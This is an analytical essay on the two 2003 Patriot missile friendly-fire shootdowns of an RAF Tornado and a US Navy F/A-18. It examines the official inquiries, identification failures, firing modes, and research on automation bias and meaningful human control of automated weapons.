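# The 2003 Patriot Friendly-Fire Shootdowns in Writing on Autonomous Weapons Policy

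## The two shootdowns and the public record

The Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system that the US Army has operated since the 1980s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries twice shot down aircraft from their own side. On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, two more missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot. The military term for mistakenly killing or attacking one's own or allied forces is fratricide, commonly known as friendly fire.

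Writers on autonomous weapons have discussed both cases for years. The Patriot can find, classify and engage a target with very little human action. The 2003 deaths therefore give people who study automated weapons or campaign against them an example from real combat that official inquiries have investigated.

The Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the public summary of a study by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The system's task was to stop tactical (short-range) ballistic missiles, and it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. In the official accounts, crews mistook both aircraft for these kinds of target. The crew that hit the Tornado took it for an anti-radiation missile, and the crews involved in the loss of the F/A-18 took it for a tactical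 ballistic missile.

### The battery and its crew

A Patriot battery is a group of vehicles. CSIS's *Patriot*, a reference page by a Washington think tank, lists a radar, a control station, launchers, a power plant and a set of antenna masts. The radar searches the sky, follows what it finds and supports the missile's flight to the target, jobs that older systems split between several radars. It covers only a sector of the sky at a time. The computer keeps a record, called a track, of each object that the radar appears to be following. A false track is one that doesn't correspond to a real object of the reported kind.

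The Army's air defence handbook of October 2000, *FM 44-100-2*, lists eight launching stations per battery. In 2003, Patriot launchers fired two families of missile. The older PAC-2 explodes near its target and throws fragments at it. The newer PAC-3, first used in combat in this war, uses its own small radar for the last part of the flight and destroys the target by hitting it.

Only the control station is staffed during a fight. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, described the inside of one he had seen while reporting with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Two soldiers sat side by side, each at a radar screen. The tactical control officer, a lieutenant, sat on the right. The tactical control assistant, a more junior soldier, sat on the left and used a joystick to "hook" a target and begin working out whether it was friendly. According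 to CSIS, the officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, the assistant carries out the launch command, and a third soldier handles communications.

Several batteries work under a battalion command centre, officially the Information and Coordination Central. The centre has its own vehicle, combines the batteries' data with data from higher headquarters, and coordinates which battery engages which target. A battery can keep fighting alone if its connection to the centre is weak or lost, which the military calls autonomous battery operation. The term can mislead readers who know the debate on autonomous weapons, because it doesn't indicate whether the machine or the crew fires.

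The battery uses IFF, identification friend or foe, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the RAF's inquiry, explains that a station on the ground or in the air sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on the aircraft answers it. IFF has five modes, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. A missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, since equipment at either end may have failed, but the Patriot's computer uses it, together with the flight profile, as one of the features by which it classifies a track as a hostile missile.

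### Two firing modes

Much of the later argument depends on how the Patriot fires. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can still abort the missile after launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

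An engineer at a prime contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriots faced Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through the many steps of an engagement by hand. CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous up to a final launch decision, which a human must make. This fits semi-automatic mode but not automatic mode as Hawley defines it.

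Launchers also have their own status, which matters for the second shootdown. A launcher on standby will not fire, even if the control station is in automatic mode. If the system is in automatic mode and the computer already holds a hostile track, moving a launcher from standby to ready removes the last barrier to firing.

Two terms from the study of people and machines recur in the literature on these cases. In supervisory control, a machine does the task and a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Military writers often call this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where nothing happens until the person acts. Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output, which shows in poor monitoring or in following the machine's advice unchecked. An example is an operator who sees a missile symbol and never looks at the target's speed, though there is time to look.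 An operator who follows a wrong output with only seconds to decide and no other information has also made an error, but it is harder to call it a bias, because relying on the machine may have been reasonable.

### Tornado ZG710

ZG710 was a Tornado GR4A flying from Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. On 22 March 2003 it was the second aircraft of a pair within a larger package of coalition aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence, the ground crew checked its IFF before engine start and found it working, though they tested only Mode 4, as was normal procedure. The mission over Iraq went as planned. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the aircrew ran their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly.

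Below them, a Patriot battery was guarding ground troops against missile attack. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. This was autonomous battery operation in the sense given above. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

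The Tornado pilot had just begun the descent towards Ali Al Salem. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the aircraft and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no response. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched. At 2348 (0248 local time on 23 March), the missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard instantly, before either had begun to eject. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

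Accounts of the Tornado shootdown agree on this order of events and differ mostly in detail. The Times reported that the aircraft approached from 23,000 feet, which may have been its height when the Patriot crew first had to assess it. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) placed the Patriot crew in Iraq, while the Ministry of Defence said the accident happened in Kuwait. Riggs heard from Army sources that the battery's radar showed an incoming cruise missile, but wrote in the same story that both lost aircraft had appeared on Patriot screens as tactical ballistic missiles. The British summary is the better guide on this point because the RAF's investigators had witness statements from both countries.

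A more painful disagreement was over whether the dead airmen were at fault. Riggs reported that one Patriot battery in Iraq first heard that they were, and press stories said they had failed to turn on their IFF. The RAF inquiry concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, accidentally or deliberately, and that the equipment had a fault the crew did not know about.

### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

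The official account of the second shootdown comes from a summary that US Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, released on 10 December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) retold it at some length. On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery identified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, also reported a missile. Its crew concluded that they and the unit they were defending were the target.

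Each report seemed to support the others, and operators at both batteries and the command centre became, in the summary's words, "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre gave an order, and two missiles left their launcher. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which circulates in an unofficial copy, Navy officials later told White's father that his son had radioed that he could see the launch as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. White tried to evade the missiles, but they reached him in less than ten seconds. The other F/A-18 returned to the carrier. A search team recovered White's body from a lake west of Karbala on 12 April.

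Riggs had published a fuller account ten months before Central Command published its own. He had travelled with the battalion, the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery, but his team had left by the night of the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources. They told him that Echo Battery's screens showed a credible ballistic missile symbol with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the battery's own position. The command centre's display showed the same missile track and a second target, which the system had labelled unknown. An officer there ordered Echo to switch its launchers to operate mode, and this set off an automated launch of two missiles. The missiles launched before anyone could open the display of the target's flight data, which would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

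According to the same account, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18's classification on screen change from an unknown target to another ballistic missile. Alpha had more time because it was further back. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to check the flight data.

Hawley wrote his account long afterwards, but drew on conversations with the Army's investigators. It adds a step before the order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. On the night of 2 April the tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command centre, said "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries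 under him were in automatic mode.

These accounts overlap a good deal, but they part company on several matters that later writers have treated as settled.

| | Central Command, through the press | Riggs | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the track was | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | The F/A-18, displayed as a ballistic missile | A false track caused by radar interference; the missile's own seeker then found the F/A-18 |
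| What the command centre ordered | "Launch status" in NBC News' quotation; a launch of two missiles in The Washington Post's paraphrase | Launchers up to operate | Launchers to ready, with no intention to fire yet |
| How the missiles came to leave | No explanation in the press accounts | An automated sequence | Automatic engagement by the first available launcher |
| Consequences for personnel | No disciplinary action | None reported; the inquiry was still open | The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

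The difference in wording matters in the second row. A reader of the Post would think that the command centre gave an order to fire. The sentence that NBC News quoted is less definite. In it, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles were launched. It leaves unclear who or what launched them. Central Command added that someone had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but gave no more detail. The accounts in the last row may not contradict each other. A board can recommend a reprimand that a commander then declines to give, and General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, ordered a review of the findings before their release. His spokeswoman told The Washington Post that she did not know the outcome of that review.

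Accounts of White's flight differ on basic facts. In April 2003 CBS News reported that he was on a bombing run when the missiles struck, but Central Command later wrote in a summary that he was heading back to his ship. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, an entry in a user-edited database, dates the loss to 00:45 local time on 3 April. A date of 2 April for the same loss may reflect only a different clock. The British summary of the Tornado loss uses a clock three hours behind local time, which would put the loss of White's aircraft at 21:45 on 2 April.

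### What the official records contain

The British summary is the most detailed public official document on either event. The junior defence minister, Ivor Caplin, announced its release in a written statement to Parliament on 14 May 2004 (Caplin 2004). The six-page summary is based on good evidence. The RAF's Board of Inquiry, a formal military investigation, had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The summary gives the sequence of events and lists contributory factors, but it does not identify the battery or state its firing mode, and it includes only five of the board's 12 recommendations. The Ministry of Defence stressed that the document relates only to the British board, although the Americans were investigating in parallel and the two sides shared their findings.

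Central Command issued its own, much less detailed findings on the Tornado that same month. The American Forces Press Service reported that a failure in the aircraft's IFF led the Patriot system to misidentify it, that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, and that investigators found no negligence. The news report gave the IFF failure as the only cause, while the RAF board listed several.

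The December 2004 summary on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, released the same day, directed readers to Central Command's website for the results. It mentioned the two shootdowns in the middle of a report of success, with nine Iraqi missiles engaged and all nine destroyed. The Post and NBC News both noted at the time that Central Command did not explain why the batteries had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. The two stories quote different sentences of the summary, so anyone who reads only one will miss either the reinforcing reports or the violated procedures.

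In January 2005 the Defense Science Board published the unclassified summary of a study that had run from August 2003 to June 2004; the full report is classified. The *DSB Newsletter* (2005) describes a review of everything from logistics to training, with an added instruction to understand the causes of all the fratricide incidents of the war. There were three, the two shootdowns and an incident on 24 March in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery because he believed its radar was targeting him. He damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The public summary is useful on the system's general weaknesses, but its couple of sentences on either shootdown are almost no help in reconstructing the sequence of events. The board also warned that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

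An appendix to that summary indicates how much other material exists. The task force heard briefings on an Army Inspector General investigation, an Air Force friendly-fire investigation, and an "additional assessment" of the F/A-18 incident in March 2004. It also heard from Raytheon, the manufacturer, and from Central Command.

The Army's own reports remain classified. The Ministry of Defence referred to two American bodies, a Board of Officers and a Safety Board. Outsiders know of the Army board's conclusions only through people who have seen or discussed them, above all Hawley, who is the public source for the recommended reprimand. The public cannot check these statements against the originals, and the originals might not settle everything either. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White's aircraft was working. If he was right, the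 investigators also had to reconstruct the most disputed minute of the F/A-18 case largely from other evidence, including the memories of tired people.

Writers have interpreted this uneven material in four main ways. The official inquiries found a combination of failures in equipment, rules, training and communication. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory emphasised misplaced trust in automation, which the organisation relied on without preparing its crews to oversee it. Some scholars and campaigners go further and argue that the crews had control only in name. Others argue that any weapon this complex and fast can be expected to have such accidents, even with careful people in charge of it.

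## The official finding that several failures combined

The defence minister, Caplin, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado. The RAF board named the Patriot missile as the immediate cause and listed eight contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence published in its summary. Later writers have often taken the same view. In 2017 CNAS, the Washington think tank that published Hawley's paper, attributed both shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compared the Tornado case to Swiss cheese, a common image in accident research in which every safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

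A list of eight factors can explain what happened or be a way of blaming nobody, depending on what effect each factor had that night.

### How the Tornado came to look like a missile

The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado, ZG710, met them as it began its descent into Ali Al Salem. In an MIT master's thesis on the case, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives towards the runway. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

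The second factor was the aircraft's failure to answer IFF interrogations. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any during the whole mission. Yet an RAF unit with Rapier air defence missiles, which regularly checked departing aircraft, had logged no fault. The board's best explanation was a power supply failure. Investigators found that some power failures in the IFF system might not show up in the cockpit, so the navigator could check that every switch was in the right position and still not know that the equipment had failed.

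The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could not use the unencrypted mode as a second check. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, but it's unclear by how much. If a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered Mode 1 either, and the board did not state in its published findings whether the fault affected the whole set.

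### How the crew came to fire

The crew fired within the rules of engagement, but the board found those rules not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. According to The Cove, the battery was also under a "weapons tight" order, which lets crews engage only targets they have identified as hostile. Such an order gives little protection when the identification is wrong.

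The board listed firing doctrine and training as a single factor. The Army had taught its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew had completed its training, but the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the missiles Iraq possessed or how to recognise a false alarm. A British coroner, Andrew Walker, was harsher at the 2006 inquest, finding that the crew had been inadequately trained, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). His judgement is close to the board's, since a soldier can complete all the required training and still be unprepared for what appears on the screen.

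The next factor the board listed was the battery's autonomous operation. Without full links to headquarters, the crew could see little beyond what their own radar detected. The Cove adds that the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. A crew with the wider air picture could have seen a known friendly aircraft flying with the unidentified one, a strong hint that both were friendly.

McCarthy's main contribution is to show how these factors depended on each other. His thesis uses a method developed by his supervisor, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure to control how the parts of a system interact, so an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The battery lacked a data link that would normally have carried IFF codes, identifications from other radars and settings suited to the local threat. Without it, the crew would have had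 to get the Mode 1 codes elsewhere and type them in by hand. They could have asked about the track by voice through the neighbouring battery, but McCarthy thought this was too slow for an apparent missile attack. The battery therefore relied on Mode 4 alone to recognise friendly aircraft, and Mode 4 had failed on the Tornado.

This makes the eight factors look less like separate pieces of bad luck. One delayed shipment of communications equipment contributed to at least two of them, and someone had decided that the battery should operate anyway because troops needed protection. McCarthy's account of the missing link is an engineer's reconstruction from the public British and American summaries, not new testimony. He also argued that battalion headquarters could have passed narrower missile criteria over the voice relay for the crew to enter by hand, a criticism that does not appear in the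 board's published findings.

### Routes and instructions

The remaining factors concerned the airspace. An American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriots. Both headquarters had liaison officers, but the procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem did not account for where the batteries were or which arcs of sky their missiles were likely to cover. Walker also criticised the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path. The Tornado was only 16 miles from its base when it was shot down.

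Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) included an early claim that the Tornado had reportedly failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The RAF board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures.

Of the eight factors, misleading instructions seem to be the weakest because they are the hardest to connect to the outcome. The board thought that the instructions for flying without IFF misled aircrew, but ZG710's crew did not know that their IFF had failed. They therefore had no reason to consult those instructions or use the separate procedures for IFF failure. The board's published explanation of this factor is one sentence long.

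### Which changes would have saved the aircraft

The board was more confident about some changes than others.

| What might have been different | The RAF board's judgement |
|---|---|
| The Tornado answers in Mode 4 | This would have prevented both the classification and the engagement |
| The crew delay firing | The system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed |
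| The crew have a wider air picture | They would have been more likely to identify a friendly aircraft |
| The battery has Mode 1 codes | The lack of codes increased the probability of the accident |
| Planners take account of the batteries | The aircraft might have taken a different route |

The first two are the only changes that the board thought would have prevented the missile classification or probably reversed it. One concerns British equipment and the other American firing doctrine, and either alone could have saved the two airmen. This is the strongest evidence against blaming only the IFF fault or only the crew's trust in the machine. A short delay would probably have been enough despite the IFF fault, and a working IFF would have kept the missile symbol off the crew's screen however much they trusted the machine. The finding also fits Walker's description of the deaths as "entirely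 avoidable", since an accident with several necessary causes can be easier to avoid than one with a single cause because there are more ways to prevent it.

The board did not estimate the effect of tighter classification criteria. If the criteria had excluded a Tornado descending to its own base, the computer would not have displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, so this change may have done as much to prevent the shootdown as a Mode 4 reply. The omission matters because the criteria were part of the automated system, as was the process that the crew had learned to trust. A fair summary of the board's findings is therefore that automation contributed to the shootdown but was not the only cause.

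### What the board recommended

Five of the board's recommendations are public, and the head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, added three more. Three of these eight concern IFF. The board asked for research into how the Tornado's IFF system could fail. The commander wanted every aircraft to complete a live exchange of IFF signals with a control authority after take-off, and he wanted a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Two more called for closer coordination of airspace, one between planning and operations staff and the other through changes to doctrine and liaison at the air operations centre.

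The other three recommendations were that the two American boards receive the full report, that British liaison officers follow up on American action, and that the report be used in the wider study of lessons from the war. In its published recommendations, the board did not directly ask for new Patriot criteria, rules of engagement or firing doctrine. A British inquiry could get British cockpits modified but depended on the Americans for changes to an American weapon, so the omission does not show that the board thought these changes mattered less.

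### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The American Defense Science Board task force reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war and found a similar mix of failures. It described the shootdowns as the product of "a complex chain of events and failures" and named three shortfalls.

The task force listed Mode 4 first, saying it had "performed very poorly". The members were not surprised, because they knew it had performed just as poorly in many training exercises, and they said they were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A 2003 Army lessons-learned briefing, quoted by Government Executive, also judged that electronic identification had "low reliability" and "too many points of failure". In earlier tests and exercises, so many stations had sent IFF requests that they overloaded aircraft transponders. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational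 testing, told the magazine that joint tests had exposed communications problems in identifying aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, an Arms Control Wonk blog post on the task force's findings, reported Coyle's explanation that officials had never given IFF the importance as an acquisition programme that they gave expensive, visible weapons.

This history weakens the simplest version of the British story, in which a freak fault in one aircraft led to the shootdown. Some later accounts have the opposite problem and leave the fault out. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, a system that treats silence as evidence that an aircraft is hostile needs other safeguards. The task force drew a similar conclusion and wanted the military to fix Mode 4 and also add measures such as safe return corridors for aircraft.

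The second shortfall was poor shared awareness of the air picture. The task force wrote that the communication links and the means of matching tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that Patriots, radar aircraft and warships routinely exchange data and agree about which track is which. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. Coyle had described a similar problem in 1995, reporting that different services and weapons used different message formats, standards and methods of combining tracks.

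Lieutenant White's F/A-18 is a good illustration. In a 2018 paper for CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, Larry Lewis wrote that an E-3 radar aircraft had tracked both F/A-18s and reported them as friendly. The Patriots tracked them too, but as unknowns, and nobody connected the two sets of tracks. Lewis had briefed the task force during its study. He listed several earlier points at which people could have made the shootdown less likely:

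- Planners put Patriots in the Karbala Gap.
- They also decided not to set up return corridors.
- The E-3's crew did not work with the others towards a common air picture.
- The Patriot operators did not compare the available information with their own radar data, something their training had not emphasised.
- They did not tell higher headquarters, which may have known more, about their engagement decisions.

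Lewis argued in the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons that diplomats paid too much attention to the person who pulls the trigger and too little to decisions made hours or days earlier. He pointed out that people who aim their own weapons also kill their comrades. On 23 March 2003, American A-10 pilots attacked US Marines near Nasiriyah, killing at least 10, after a Marine company called for air support without knowing where its sister company was. By his count, fratricide accounted for 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main combat phase, or 17%. Such cases show that friendly fire doesn't require an automated weapon, but automation could still have played a large part in the Patriot shootdowns. Lewis himself wrote that the Patriot fired automatically at White's aircraft.

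The third shortfall the task force found was that the Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. Operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make this possible. It expected future wars to be harder, because Patriots might have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time.

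By December 2004 the U.S. Army had reported changes in two of these areas. It had added satellite radio to the battalion command centre to improve its links with higher headquarters, and it had changed the software to classify objects and match tracks better.

People with different interests could all find support in the task force's summary. SpaceNews led its report with the finding that Patriots had too much autonomy, and it treated poor identification and data sharing as other factors. Raytheon emphasized those other factors instead. Its spokesman told MIT Technology Review, in *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), that two of the main shortfalls "transcend just the Patriot". He was quoting the task force almost word for word, but he left out the shortfall that concerned Raytheon's own product.

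Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed the Patriot's poor record in the 1991 Gulf War, thought the official explanations missed defects in the weapon. He suspected that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals and created false targets, which the system then matched with real aircraft. He also argued that the missiles' homing was faulty, because two of them had made large course corrections to hit aircraft far from the paths of their supposed targets. Neither official list includes these faults. Postol was not part of the investigations, but his suspicion about false targets resembles the account of the F/A-18 case that Hawley later published after talking to investigators. The RAF board explained the Tornado shootdown without a false target, because the real aircraft met the criteria for a missile. The official lists may still have missed a cause, which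 is a bigger worry for the F/A-18 because the public record of that case is thinner.

### One error in 20,500 flights, or two in eleven engagements

The task force's best argument that the surroundings contributed to the shootdowns is the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights), and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The task force rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriots shot down two of the friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties (about 0.005%).

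But the same two losses account for 18% of the 11 Patriot engagements, of which nine were of real missiles and two were of friendly aircraft.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is close to the probability that a Patriot will shoot down a pilot who is about to take off. The second is the share of Patriot engagements in which the target is a friend, which matters to the person about to launch. That share can be alarmingly high even when the error rate is very low. If friends vastly outnumber enemies, there are few engagements, and even rare mistakes can make up a large share of them.

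A system that was tolerable in the war its designers expected could be unacceptable in the war where it was used, because the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles at defended areas, Patriots had engaged them all, and the error rate per friendly flight had stayed the same, the two lost aircraft would have made up about 1% of engagements, with no improvement in the Patriot or its crews. With only nine missiles, the Army would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties to get down to 1%.

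The per-sortie figure can be used to argue that the shootdowns were rare accidents in a crowded sky. The task force made a similar argument, noting that with about 60 Patriot units deployed, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so "even very-low-probability failures" could kill someone. But many of the 41,000 flights may never have come within range of a battery, and the risk to those that did was higher than the average. The figure also counts only mistakes that ended in a launch. According to Government Executive, a Patriot misidentified the F-16 in the third friendly-fire incident after its crew left it on automatic while they took cover, but neither calculation includes that mistake.

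The per-engagement figure suits an argument about whether crews should fire when the system prompts them to. It excludes the enormous number of friendly aircraft that Patriots correctly left alone, and it rests on so few events that one fewer shootdown would have lowered it to 10% and one more would have raised it to 25%. Even so, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18% rate unacceptable and said it was why the commanding general of the Army's air and missile defence centre had asked for a separate study of human performance.

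## The Army Research Laboratory's account of misplaced trust

Michael Vane, the general who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, home of the Army's air defence school, asked for that study. He wanted to know how operators could be alert at the right moment, and in an email he described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley received the email in 2004 through his director, who had added only three question marks. Hawley, who knew what it was about, told the director that the shootdowns had not surprised him, and he later called them "incidents waiting to happen".

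Hawley argues that the Army automated the Patriot without working out what job this left for the crew, and then taught the crew to trust the machine. The official inquiries also found fault with the automation and the training, but listed them as separate problems. Hawley treats them as parts of one chain of causes that began with decisions made years before the war and ended with the crews' mistakes.

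### A general's question

Vane's concern gave the study its name, the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley (2007) recalled in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the general already blamed a "lack of vigilance" among operators, who seemed not to take in what their displays showed them, and an "absolute trust in automation".

The project staff spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. In describing the method, Hawley does not mention interviews with the crews who had fired. The team briefed Vane in October.

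Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got itself into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable. He did not want another reconstruction of the two nights, since the boards had already done that. The team answered with a logic model, a diagram of causes and effects. Hawley described it as broad and conceptual, and said it was meant to point towards solutions and not to lay more blame.

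Because of this choice, the work offers reasons why Patriot crews in general were likely to rely too much on the machine, but it can't establish what any particular operator saw or thought in the minute before a launch. Vane had also supplied a diagnosis with his question, so the team set out to explain a failure of trust more than to test whether one had occurred.

### From automation to misplaced trust

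The model starts with what Hawley called "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate a function, and users adopt the result, without due regard for how this affects human performance. Operators are then expected to handle whatever the machine can't. According to Hawley, the Patriot's designers and testers paid little explicit attention to what these leftover tasks were, whether people could reasonably do them, how to train operators for them, or how reliable the decisions of machine and crew together would be.

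This might have mattered less if the Patriot had been reliable, but a series of operational tests had indicated that its automated logic could misclassify what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training and procedures did not take it into account. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested that assumption.

Hawley blamed both developers and users for this. The developers kept looking for a technical fix, such as more artificial intelligence or better ways to recognise aircraft that don't answer a query. The users stopped pressing them after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot seemed to have done well against Iraqi Scuds. Crews still believed the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

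This stemmed from what the Army's investigators called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", a phrase Hawley took from their classified reports. He also gave a version of the branch's motto that ends with "trusting the system without question". The British board's published wording, about teaching crews to trust the system, is milder.

The branch's training made the habit worse. The Army board criticised its "rote drills" and concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" to be operated by crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley explained that soldiers can learn some of a battery's work by repetition, such as packing up, moving and setting up the equipment, because it follows a fixed sequence. An air battle has no fixed sequence, but the branch taught both in much the same way. Hawley borrowed the word "experiosclerosis" from two researchers, Klein and Pierce, to describe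 crews that become good at their routines and mistake this for readiness to fight. Official evaluations encouraged the mistake because they scored the routines too.

The last prewar factor was the branch's tendency to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery's control station and the battalion command centre, the two places where someone might have questioned a track. Hawley argued that, by the time the war began, all of this had created the conditions for automation bias.

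Hawley warned against blaming the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. No single person had decided to turn them from operators into supervisors. That change happened gradually over about 25 years, as each new threat brought more automation. He later objected to the reprimand that the Army board recommended for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch, and Hawley called that judgment an obvious case of hindsight bias.

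Hawley's chain of causes leaves out much of what the other inquiries found. The Defense Science Board's task force put the failures of Mode 4 and the missing links between sensors ahead of the Patriot's operating philosophy, but Hawley mainly covers the operating philosophy. The omission is understandable because Vane had asked about human performance. Still, the chain better explains why a crew would believe a false missile symbol than why a Tornado with a failed IFF set produced one.

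### What would count as control

In October 2004, the team recommended that the Army re-examine its automation, its operators' roles and its command relationships so that people could supervise the system effectively. It also recommended that the Army develop more expert crews and command teams. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) put the first recommendation more plainly in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, writing that the Army should redefine the operators' roles to provide "meaningful human oversight".

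They also defined their terms, which official requirements for human control often fail to do. Oversight is meaningful if it is "actual and not theoretical or abstract". Positive human control exists when the decision to shoot or hold fire comes from conscious problem solving rather than from uncritical agreement with the machine. By this standard, an operator who authorises every launch by hand may still lack positive control.

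Hawley wrote that the Defense Science Board reinforced these conclusions a month later. The board's task force had ended its study in June 2004, before the laboratory briefed Vane, so it probably reached its view separately. But both groups drew on the military's own investigations, so their agreement is weaker support for the conclusions than if they had used different evidence.

### Experts in place of drilled crews

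Most of what the laboratory published over the next three years was about how to carry out the two recommendations. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) wrote *The Human Side of Automation* as a primer for commanders, designers and trainers. They did not propose going back to manual control, because missiles approach too fast and they thought air defence had become "too demanding to consider any other approach" than automated support. Designers could not choose whether the operator became a supervisor, because the change of role came with the automation.

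Much of the primer explains why supervising is hard. Designers often give the machine everything it can do and leave people the rest. The remaining work may be too little to keep anyone attentive. In vigilance studies, even highly motivated people find it hard to keep watching for more than about half an hour when little is happening. The work may also be a set of unrelated tasks from which an operator can't build a mental picture of how the system works. Such an operator is slow to notice when something unusual happens and to step in. Better automation doesn't necessarily help because, according to results the primer cites, the more reliable a system is, the more harm it does when it fails.

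Hawley and colleagues thought that greater skill could offset some of this. Experienced people in similar jobs can follow a situation with less effort and recover their grasp of it faster after an interruption. The primer divides what an operator needs into knowledge of facts and rules, judgement about what to do, and the ability to carry it out on the console. The Army taught the facts in classrooms and console operation in simulators, but spent little time on the judgement that connects them. This criticism is more useful than "rote drills" because it identifies what was missing.

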